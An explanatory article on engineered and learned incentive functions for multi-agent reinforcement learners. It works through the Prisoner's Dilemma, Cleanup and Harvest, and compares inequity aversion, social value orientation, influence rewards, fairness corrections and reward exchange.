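# Engineered and learned incentive functions for steering self-interested reinforcement learners toward general welfare

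## What problem are incentive functions meant to solve?

An incentive function adds rewards or penalties to a learning program's task reward to change what the program learns to do. Researchers use these functions in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn side by side in one environment. The functions are meant to prevent a failure in which every program gets better at earning its own reward, but all of them end up with less than they could have had.

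### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into probabilities of actions. The goal of training is to find a policy that maximizes total reward over time. Later rewards normally count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

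Policy gradient methods increase an agent's expected total reward J in small steps. J depends on the policy's adjustable parameters θ (the weights of the network). The agent plays for a while, estimates how J would change with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to increase J: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the learning rate. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo et al., 2023) gives the gradient ∇J as the average of Q(s,a)∇log π(a|s). Here Q(s,a) is the expected total reward after action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes a more probable in that state. Actions that lead to high reward therefore become more likely, and others less likely. Each such step is called a policy update, and it uses only the agent's own reward.

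With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. The reward that comes from the environment is called the extrinsic reward. Each agent often observes only part of the state. One agent's action can change another's reward, and each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. An independent learner ignores these changes and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

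### The Prisoner's Dilemma, in numbers

The Prisoner's Dilemma is about the smallest game in which this goes wrong. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs per round, with agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
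| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone. Both agents then get −2, although both would have gotten −1 if they had cooperated.

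Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Averaged over the four cells of the table, agent 1's expected reward per round is −2 − θ₁ + 2θ₂, and agent 2's is −2 − θ₂ + 2θ₁. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own reward by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, but the agent's policy update reflects only the 1-point loss. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) does the same calculation for the repeated game and finds that the slope of an agent's expected return with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −1, up to a constant factor for discounting, no matter how cooperative the other agent is.

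Suppose both agents start by cooperating with probability 0.5, which gives each an expected reward of −1.5, and each update changes that probability by 0.1. After one update, both cooperate with probability 0.4 and expect −1.6. Each agent's own step raised its expected reward by 0.1, but the other agent's step lowered it by 0.2. After four more updates, both always defect and receive −2.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible in principle. Agents that remember the last round can play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's previous move. Two such agents earn −1 each per round, and tit-for-tat is one of infinitely many equilibria of the endlessly repeated game. Ordinary learners rarely learn to cooperate, however. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of independent learners whose policies could depend on the previous round, and by the end they averaged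 −1.98 per round, almost exactly the reward for mutual defection. The average was the same whether the learners used exact gradients or estimates from sampled play. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), the cooperative equilibria are notoriously hard to reach through self-interested reward maximisation.

Still, the drift to defection is strong but not inevitable. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners, all playing each other, in a game where a cooperator gives up half as much as the other player gains (the same ratio as in the table above). Each learner had two traits: reciprocity, its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and forgiveness, its chance of cooperating after the other player defected. When every learner had a learning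 rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat and nearly the best possible collective payoff.

Forgiveness collapses early in both populations. From then on, a player benefits from cooperating with another only if the other's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than the ratio of cost to benefit, here one half. Slow learners have not yet lost their reciprocity at this point, so their presence makes cooperation worthwhile for the rest. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) presents another exception. Agents that estimate the value of each action and train by self-play can learn the "Pavlov" policy, which cooperates after rounds in which both players chose the same action and defects otherwise. This result depends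 on three assumptions, and in the simulations the policy did not appear when any one assumption failed. Neither exception is much help to someone who wants two ordinary policy gradient learners to cooperate.

### Fear, greed and dilemmas that unfold over time

The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a wider class. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff of a lone defector and S for the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. A two-player game is a social dilemma when

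- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being the only one to cooperate;
- 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation;
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The running example, with R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, passes every test. It contains both greed and fear, each worth 1 point. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) explains that a game with only greed is Chicken and a game with only fear is the Stag Hunt. The difference matters when designing incentives, because a penalty for exploiting cooperators removes the temptation but not the fear of cooperating alone.

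In a world where agents move around, no single action is called "cooperate", so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if it has separate sets of cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run rewards, from some state, satisfy the inequalities above. They tested this with games including Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can use a beam to temporarily remove each other from play. Hitting the rival gives no direct reward, but independent learners still learned to use the beam when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival away for longer.

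For larger groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the payoff table with payoffs that depend on the number of cooperators. Let C(k) and D(k) be the average payoffs of a cooperator and of a defector when k of the N agents cooperate. The group faces a sequential social dilemma if C(N) > D(0), C(N) > C(1), and fear or greed is present. (The paper prints C(0) instead of C(1), which must be an error because a group without cooperators has no cooperator payoff.) An agent with k cooperating companions earns C(k+1) by cooperating and D(k) by defecting. Fear means that D(k) is larger than C(k+1) when k is small, and greed means that it is larger when k is large. The dilemma is called intertemporal if defecting is also the best choice in the short run and the harm arrives later. Such cases are especially hard for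 learners because they have to connect a present gain with a distant loss.

### Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest

Three games of this kind recur in the experiments. The simplest is Escape Room, which Yang and colleagues introduced. Each agent starts in the middle of a room and can go to a lever or to a door. An agent that leaves by the door receives a reward of 10, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull the lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or for moving while too few agents are at the lever, and loses nothing for staying put. The episode ends when an agent gets out or after five steps. The best possible total reward is 9 with two agents and one required lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two required pullers. Independent policy gradient learners either stayed where they were or all went for the door, and their combined reward was negative.

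Escape Room is an odd social dilemma under a strict definition, because two agents who both pull the lever lose 1 each on that move and would have done better to stand still. In the good outcome, one agent takes a loss so that the other can win, but the agent pulling the lever has no reason to accept that loss without some kind of compensation.

In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in a field. Apple growth depends on a separate body of water that gradually fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing once it passes a certain level. Every episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent clears some of the waste. Agents get no reward for cleaning and can't pick apples while they do it. This is a public goods dilemma because the few agents who clean give up reward, while all agents share the benefit.

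In Harvest, by contrast, the apples are there from the start. Each again gives a reward of 1, but apples grow back faster where more uncollected apples remain nearby, and a patch that has been picked bare never recovers. Agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, which makes Harvest a commons dilemma.

Hughes and colleagues ran both games with five agents, who could also fine one another with a beam. To check that the games were dilemmas, they altered the environment to force some agents to cooperate or to free-ride, then compared the rewards of cooperators and free-riders. Their independent learners failed to find a good outcome for the group in either game. Yang and colleagues later used a smaller version of Cleanup, with two agents, episodes of 50 steps and no fining beam, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

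### Why not pay everyone the group total?

An obvious remedy is to give every agent the sum of all rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this sum is −4 + θ₁ + θ₂, so the slope on each agent's own cooperation changes from −1 to +1, and both agents learn to cooperate.

Larger games introduce a credit assignment problem. If five agents in Cleanup all receive the same total reward, the one that cleaned the water gets as much as the one that stood idle, and each agent's reward also varies with what the other four try. Du and colleagues describe how agents under a shared reward can become complacent, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues consider naive optimisation of the group reward ineffective for this reason. Training a single central controller for all the agents avoids some of this, but the controller then has to choose among combinations of actions, and five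 agents with eight actions each have 32,768 combinations per step.

The group total is a good target when there are few agents and one party controls all of them, so the objection from scale has limits. In their two-agent Cleanup, Yang and colleagues trained a central system on the joint reward and used its score as an approximate upper bound for every other method.

Often no such party exists, and Yang and colleagues point out that self-interested parties may not adopt a global reward. Suppose two companies each own one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both train their agents on the total reward, each company earns −1 per round. If one company quietly goes back to training on its own payoff, its agent will defect against a cooperator and the company will earn 0, so the owners now face the dilemma that the group reward removed for their agents.

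### Engineered and learned incentives

An incentive function changes the reward each agent receives, while each agent still maximises its own reward. Suppose that agent 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives an extra u whenever it cooperates and an extra v whenever it defects. Yang and colleagues derive that the slope of its expected reward with respect to its probability of cooperating becomes u − v − 1, which is positive when u exceeds v by more than 1.

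A person fixes the form and parameters of an engineered incentive function before training starts. The best-known example is inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning less or more than the others. Training sets the parameters of a learned incentive function, usually while the agents are still learning. Learning to Incentivize Others, the method of Yang and colleagues, gives each agent a second network that outputs payments to the other agents. This method is learning-aware, meaning that it accounts for how a payment will change the recipients' policy updates. A learning-oblivious method trains the incentives by ordinary reinforcement learning and does not model how the recipients learn.

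The contrast between engineered and learned incentives tends to obscure other differences, such as who sets the incentive. This may be a designer, the agents themselves, or a planner, which is a central party that sets incentives for everyone but does not choose anyone's actions. A planner can follow a fixed schedule or learn one, so the incentives it sets can be either engineered or learned.

The labels "engineered" and "learned" also don't indicate who gives up reward when an incentive is applied. Inequity aversion penalties change only the training signal of the agent that has them, leaving other agents' rewards unchanged. Under gifting, a scheme that Du and colleagues review, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains. Yang and colleagues also penalize the giver, but through a weighted cost term in the objective of its incentive network, and they set the weight to zero in their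 Prisoner's Dilemma runs. Givers therefore lost nothing in those runs, which makes cooperation easier to induce than it would be between two companies with real budgets.

Incentive functions also differ in whose objective they serve. The incentive network of Yang and colleagues is trained to increase the extrinsic reward of the agent that gives the incentive, and any benefit to the group is a by-product. A planner can aim at social welfare directly. Welfare is most often measured as the sum of extrinsic rewards, but Du and colleagues list other measures, including the reward of the worst-off agent. The choice of measure can change which outcome ranks higher. In the two-agent Escape Room, when one agent is at the lever and the other is at the door, their total reward is 9, the highest possible, but the worst-off agent gets −1, less than if both had stayed where they were.

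## How can a designer write concern for others into an agent's reward?

The most direct way is to add a term that depends on what the other agents earn.

### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion does this. It comes from economics, where Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 as a model of human preferences. Hughes and colleagues turned it into a reward for reinforcement learners. When agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N agents, its utility is

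Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The first penalty grows with the others' lead over agent i, and the second with agent i's lead over them. The technical names are disadvantageous and advantageous inequity aversion, but envy and guilt will do. The designer sets the envy weight α (a different α from the learning rate) and the guilt weight β.

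In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents earn different amounts only when one cooperates and the other defects. The gap is then 3 points, so the payoffs become:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3 − 3α, −3β |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −3β, −3 − 3α | −2, −2 |

If β is above 1/3, a lone defector gets less than −1, so cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation. Defection is still the best reply to defection, because it gives −2 while cooperating gives −3 − 3α. Envy widens that advantage from 1 point to 1 + 3α. Guilt therefore removes greed, the incentive to exploit a cooperator, but envy adds to fear, the incentive to avoid being exploited. The result is a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

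The agents' starting probabilities of cooperating determine which of the two outcomes they reach. The slope of agent 1's expected utility with respect to its own probability of cooperating is now −1 − 3α + 3(α + β)θ₂, where θ₂ is the probability that agent 2 cooperates. If both agents start at 0.5, the slope is positive only when the guilt weight β exceeds the envy weight α by more than 2/3. Agents with a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy therefore still drift to defection, even though neither would gain by leaving mutual cooperation. Raising the guilt weight to 1 makes them cooperate, but adding an envy weight of 1 makes them defect again. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people have more envy than guilt, and two agents like that would always end up defecting in this game if they started at 0.5.

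### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that everyone's payoff arrives at once. In Cleanup or Harvest, an agent that picks an apple is 1 point ahead for a single step, even if all the agents pick equally many apples over the episode. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time. Each agent has a trace, updated at every step t by

eᵢᵗ = γλeᵢᵗ⁻¹ + rᵢᵗ

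where γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old rewards fade. The agent then receives its actual reward rᵢᵗ minus the envy and guilt penalties, with traces in place of payoffs:

uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

The published equation has a misprint in the guilt term, which subtracts agent j's trace from itself. *Fairness over Equality* prints the indices correctly.

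In a sweep over weights, Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. This guilt weight is far below the 1/3 needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the traces magnify its effect. If one agent earns g more than another at every step, the gap between their traces grows toward g/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, for example, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.9405), or about 16.8, so a guilt weight of 0.05 acts like a weight of 0.84 on the gap per step. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that kept exploiting a cooperator would gain 1 point per round but lose about 2.5 to guilt.

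This estimate is sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.9 the effective weight is 0.46, and with λ = 0.99 it is 2.5. Group size matters too, because the penalty averages over the other agents. If two of five agents clean and the other three pick apples at the same rate, each picker's guilt penalty comes from only two of the four other agents, which halves its effective weight to 0.42.

Even 0.84 is too low by one calculation in the same paper's appendix. The calculation covers the first few steps, when a defector earns d, a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, and cooperation has not yet helped anyone. The gap between their earnings is then no larger than the gain from defecting, so guilt makes cooperation the better choice only if the guilt weight times the share of cooperators exceeds 1. The threshold is lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperating also gives the other agent 2 points. Something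 similar has to happen in Cleanup, where clearing waste soon produces apples for others and so shrinks the gap that causes the guilt.

### Guilt works in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately in groups of five agents. The agents trained with A3C, a policy gradient method that runs many copies of the game in parallel. Each agent could see every player's trace.

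In Cleanup, guilt raised the group's total reward well above that of ordinary learners. Two of the five agents settled into cleaning large amounts of waste while the others mostly picked apples. Envy did not help, because an envious agent can fine the free-riders, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest the pattern reversed. Guilt in all five agents brought only a small improvement, probably because whether an apple is safe to pick changes quickly with the state of the surrounding patch. Envy brought a much larger improvement, even when only one agent had it.

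The envious agents got their results by fining others with a beam. Each hit takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from the target. If a rival's trace is 10 points ahead, a weight of 5 averaged over four other agents makes the envy penalty 12.5 points at that step, and a single hit eliminates the gap. Overharvesters are the agents most likely to be ahead, so the envious agents fine them at about the time they overharvest, and the overharvesters learn to stop. Each hit also removes 51 points from the group's total, the value of 51 apples, so apple consumption improved much more than collective reward did.

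When another experiment delayed the penalties, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. This supports the explanation that inequity aversion works as an early warning, since a penalty for being ahead arrives with the apples, long before the harm from overharvesting.

This approach has fairly serious limits. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required nearly every agent to have the guilt term. A company that removed the term from its own agent could let the other agents do the cleaning. The designer must also choose the right mix of envious, guilty and ordinary agents, and the paper leaves open whether evolution could find such preferences instead.

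Envy can also be purely destructive. In a small game from the same paper, one agent starts with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent has a button that deletes the richer agent's remaining apples. Pressing the button gains the poorer agent nothing. Ordinary learners didn't press it, but envious agents did.

### Choosing a target split

Inequity aversion always pulls toward equal rewards. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose a different target. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how a person likes to divide resources between themselves and others. The method first computes a reward angle

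θ = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ)

where r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other agents. When all rewards are positive or zero, the angle is 0° if agent i gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. The agent then maximises

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θˢⱽᴼ − θ|

where θˢⱽᴼ is its target angle and w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° makes an agent individualistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) adds a competitive orientation, which aims to maximise the difference between one's own outcome and everyone else's.

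The angle is misleading when rewards are negative. With the original payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator gets −3 while the other agent gets 0, and the formula gives an angle of 0°, as if the cooperator had received all the reward. Adding 3 to every payoff fixes this. Each agent then gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

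Suppose that missing the target by 45° lowers an agent's reward by k points, with k above 1. A prosocial agent cooperates with a cooperator, because exploiting it would give 3 − k instead of 2. But it defects against a defector, as an inequity-averse agent does. An altruistic agent cooperates in both cases. Against a cooperator, it gets 2 − k by cooperating and 3 − 2k by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − k by defecting. The altruistic target therefore removes fear as well as greed as a motive to defect, which lets defectors exploit the agent.

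McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target. In mixed populations, each agent's target came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. The table shows the collective reward late in training and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

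| Targets | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists earned a high total reward, but a small minority of agents collected most of it. Some agents still had to eat the apples, and a few specialised in doing so while most specialised in helping. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in a related experiment that trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. Total reward went up, but in Cleanup the researchers found no solution worth more than 20 points in which every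 agent finished above zero.

The mixed populations with a mean of 75° avoided most of this inequality, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. Across all means, the median agent in HarvestPatch earned 27.8 in a mixed population and 15.8 in a uniform one; in Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and tended to go and clean while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often left a patch's last apple and kept further from other agents, which prevented several agents from stripping the same patch.

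McKee and colleagues attribute these results to the diversity of targets, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform ones in average target as well as diversity. At a mean of 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference in Cleanup (6 against 1). A wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median reward in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. Perhaps a uniform target a little short of full altruism would do nearly as well.

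The researchers chose the weight w (0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup) by testing altruistic populations, then used the same values for all the other populations. A prosocial population might have done better with a weight chosen for it.

### Rewarding influence on others

Both of these designs need access to other agents' rewards. Jaques and colleagues wanted to do without it, so they rewarded agents for having an effect on what others do. At each step, agent k's total reward is a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and

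cₖ = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's next action in situation sⱼ, given what agent k actually did. The second is the average of those probabilities over every action agent k could have taken, weighted by how likely agent k was to take each one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. If agent j would have acted the same way whatever agent k did, the influence reward is zero. Averaged over many steps, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other.

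The influence reward has no term for other agents' welfare. Suppose agent 2 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always copies agent 1's last move, and agent 1 cooperates nine times out of ten. When agent 1 cooperates, its influence reward is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. When it defects, the reward is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, because its defections are rare and change agent 2's behaviour more. Agent 1's average influence reward is highest when it cooperates exactly half the time. Any benefit to the group has to come from the structure of the game, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may not always be cooperative.

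In the games tested, rewarding an agent for influencing others' actions mostly led it to help them. In one Cleanup run, an agent with this influence reward learned to move only when it was going to an apple. Other agents could not see the whole orchard, so they began to treat its movements as a sign that apples had grown. In a simpler test, one agent could release another from a box or ignore it and eat from an endless supply of apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, since a trapped agent has few actions to influence.

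In the basic version, training requires direct access to the other agents' policies, and the agents that influence cannot themselves be influenced. A second version applies the influence reward only to messages. This makes harmful influence less likely, because listeners train on their own extrinsic reward and can ignore messages that don't help them. Listeners that responded more to messages did in fact earn more. In a third version, each agent trains a network to predict what the others will do, so it needs to see only their actions. Jaques and colleagues report these final collective rewards for five agents:

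| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the ordinary learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The version with predicted actions needs the least information and did best in Cleanup, but it did worse than inequity aversion in Harvest. The inequity aversion scores come from the earlier paper, not a new run under the same conditions, so small differences mean little. The researchers also discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer harvester inflates the group's total. Later work also compared inequity aversion with a learned incentive in Cleanup.

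### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Envy and guilt terms use reward as a sign of behaviour. An agent that earns more than others has presumably been defecting, and one that earns less has been cooperating. This inference can fail when agents earn the same after contributing very different amounts, or when they behave identically but earn different amounts because their opportunities differ.

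*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) addresses the first problem, that inequity aversion treats a cleaner and a free-rider with 10 points each the same. The method multiplies each other agent's trace by that agent's impact, a number between 0 and 1, before the comparison. It estimates impact as the difference between a network's predictions of the next state with and without that agent. If the free-rider's impact is 0.2 and the cleaner's is 0.9, their 10 points count as 2 and 9.

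Somewhat oddly, the method now gives an agent that also has 10 points more guilt toward the free-rider than toward the cleaner. The rationale is that agents should take responsibility for those who contribute least and face the most pressure to keep up with those who contribute most. Impact also includes harmful changes, so an agent that strips an orchard could score highly on it. Still, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi report 54% more total reward than with inequity aversion in Cleanup and 39% more in Harvest. The gains over the influence reward were 20% and 44%.

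Some designs make equality an explicit goal. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace each agent's reward with

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the group's average, c is the largest reward available in one step and ε is a small constant. An agent does best when the group earns a lot and the agent itself earns exactly the average. In a test with four agents and one resource that only one of them could occupy at a time, selfish learners used the resource most, but at least one agent got nothing. The new reward produced the most equal shares with slightly lower use. The agents there were interchangeable, so equal shares were a reasonable thing to want.

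*Fairness over Equality* deals with agents that are not interchangeable. Its main example happens to be the Prisoner's Dilemma from before, with 5 points taken off every payoff of agent 2, who has a prior conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

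Selfish agents still each gain 1 by defecting, but the incentives of inequity-averse agents have changed a lot. Agent 1 is ahead in every cell, so its only inequity penalty is guilt. Switching from defecting to cooperating shrinks its lead by 3 points, whatever agent 2 does. With a guilt weight above 1/3, it therefore always cooperates, even against a defector.

Agent 2 is behind in every cell, so only the envy term affects its reward. Defecting gains it 1 point and narrows the gap by 3, so it always defects, and a higher envy weight makes defecting more attractive. Although the incentive was meant to produce cooperation, it leads to a single equilibrium in which one agent exploits the other and the two end up at −3 and −5.

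The first correction rescales each agent's trace to its own range. In the envy and guilt terms (but not in the extrinsic reward), an agent's trace e becomes (e − eₘᵢₙ)/(eₘₐₓ − eₘᵢₙ), where eₘᵢₙ and eₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest values of that trace so far. With the payoffs in the table, both agents get 0.67 for mutual cooperation, which now looks fair, and 0.33 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The gap between exploiter and exploited also falls from 3 to 1, so guilt needs a weight above 1 to have the effect that a weight of 1/3 had before.

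The second correction multiplies each agent's social weights by that agent's "social drive modifier", usually so that advantaged agents care more. The third lets agents work with local information. Each agent reads the traces of the agents it can see, and for the others it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent within view.

The researchers tested the corrected rewards in Harvest, with ten agents, and in Coins, with two. In Coins, each agent has a colour. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour, so two agents that grab everything earn nothing on average. In one variant of each game, some agents earned 1.5 per item and others 0.5. In another, some agents had different abilities, such as a wider beam in Harvest, which removed any agent it hit from play for 25 steps.

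In Harvest with unequal rewards, ordinary inequity aversion penalized the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high-reward agents. Under social value orientation with a target of 45°, the low-reward agents kept moving but aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, because removing a richer agent from play narrows the gap. With the corrected versions, both types of agent cooperated and the targeted attacks stopped. In Coins with unequal rewards, corrected inequity aversion led both agents to collect only their own coins, while the original version achieved this only partly.

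*Fairness over Equality* plots these results as learning curves over five million steps, averaged over ten trials, but gives no table of final scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to estimate. The experiments also apply all three corrections together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

The modifiers are especially questionable because their values would be difficult to guess from a description of the game. For inequity aversion in Coins, they were 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward agent, on top of base weights of 0.05 for envy and 0.1 for guilt. The corrected agents therefore had much larger social weights than the uncorrected ones, though the comparisons were on a smaller scale. In Coins with unequal abilities, the modifiers were 13.5 for the standard agent and 8 for the agent with the unusual ability. The researchers suggest learning the modifiers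 during training, but in these experiments a person had to set them in advance for each type of agent.

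## How do hand-designed payments and penalties change what agents choose?

Envy, guilt and target splits change how an agent judges an outcome. A designer can also reward the wanted behaviour directly, and in a small game the right payment is easy to calculate.

### A fixed payment for cooperating

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives a payment x whenever it cooperates. Against a cooperator, it then gets −1 + x by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −3 + x by cooperating and −2 by defecting. In both cases, cooperating is better exactly when x is above 1. A payment above 1 therefore makes cooperation dominant, or the best choice whatever the other agent does.

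A payment just above 1 works slowly. With a payment of 1.1, the slope of the agent's expected reward is only 0.1, so a gradient learner moves toward cooperation at a tenth of the speed it would move toward defection without the payment.

A fine of x for defecting changes the slope by the same amount as a payment of x for cooperating. Once both agents cooperate, however, a payment of 1.5 requires someone to hand out 3 points per round, while no fines are charged. The agents can also fund the payments themselves, each giving x to the other whenever the other cooperates. The threshold for x is still 1, and the two payments cancel when both cooperate.

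The threshold equals the gain from defecting, so it can change when the payoffs do. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem with the same four payoffs in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. Multiplying every payoff by c changes the gain from defecting from 1 to c, so the payment must exceed c. A payment of 1.5 is therefore too small if the payoffs double, and 15 times the threshold if they shrink to a tenth. Adding the same number to every payoff does not change the threshold.

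Normalising rewards to a standard spread, as many training setups do, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the payment and the gain from defecting together. Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a scheme in which agents exchange reward differences that grow and shrink with the payoffs.

The threshold for the single-round game has a very short proof, which applies to any learner that ends up choosing the action with the higher expected reward. The proof assumes that the designer knows the payoffs and can recognise cooperation. Recognising cooperation is the harder of the two in a game like Cleanup. A designer could reward an agent for each piece of waste it clears, but the right amount depends on how dirty the water is and how many others are already cleaning.

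### Exchanging shares of reward

Reward exchange avoids the need to recognise cooperation. Each agent keeps a share s of whatever it earns and gives the rest to the other agents in equal parts. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, write agent i's reward after the exchange as

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1) · Σⱼ Rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, of which it now bears only s. It also raises the other agent's payoff by 2, of which it receives 1 − s. The net effect is −s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − 3s, which is positive when s is below 2/3. If both agents keep 60%, for example, the payoffs become:

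| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.8, −1.2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.2, −1.8 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now dominant by 0.2 points in each column. The exchange only moves reward between the agents, so it needs no outside budget. Unlike a fixed payment, it still works when all payoffs are multiplied by c, because the reward an agent gives up by cooperating and the benefit it gets back scale by the same factor.

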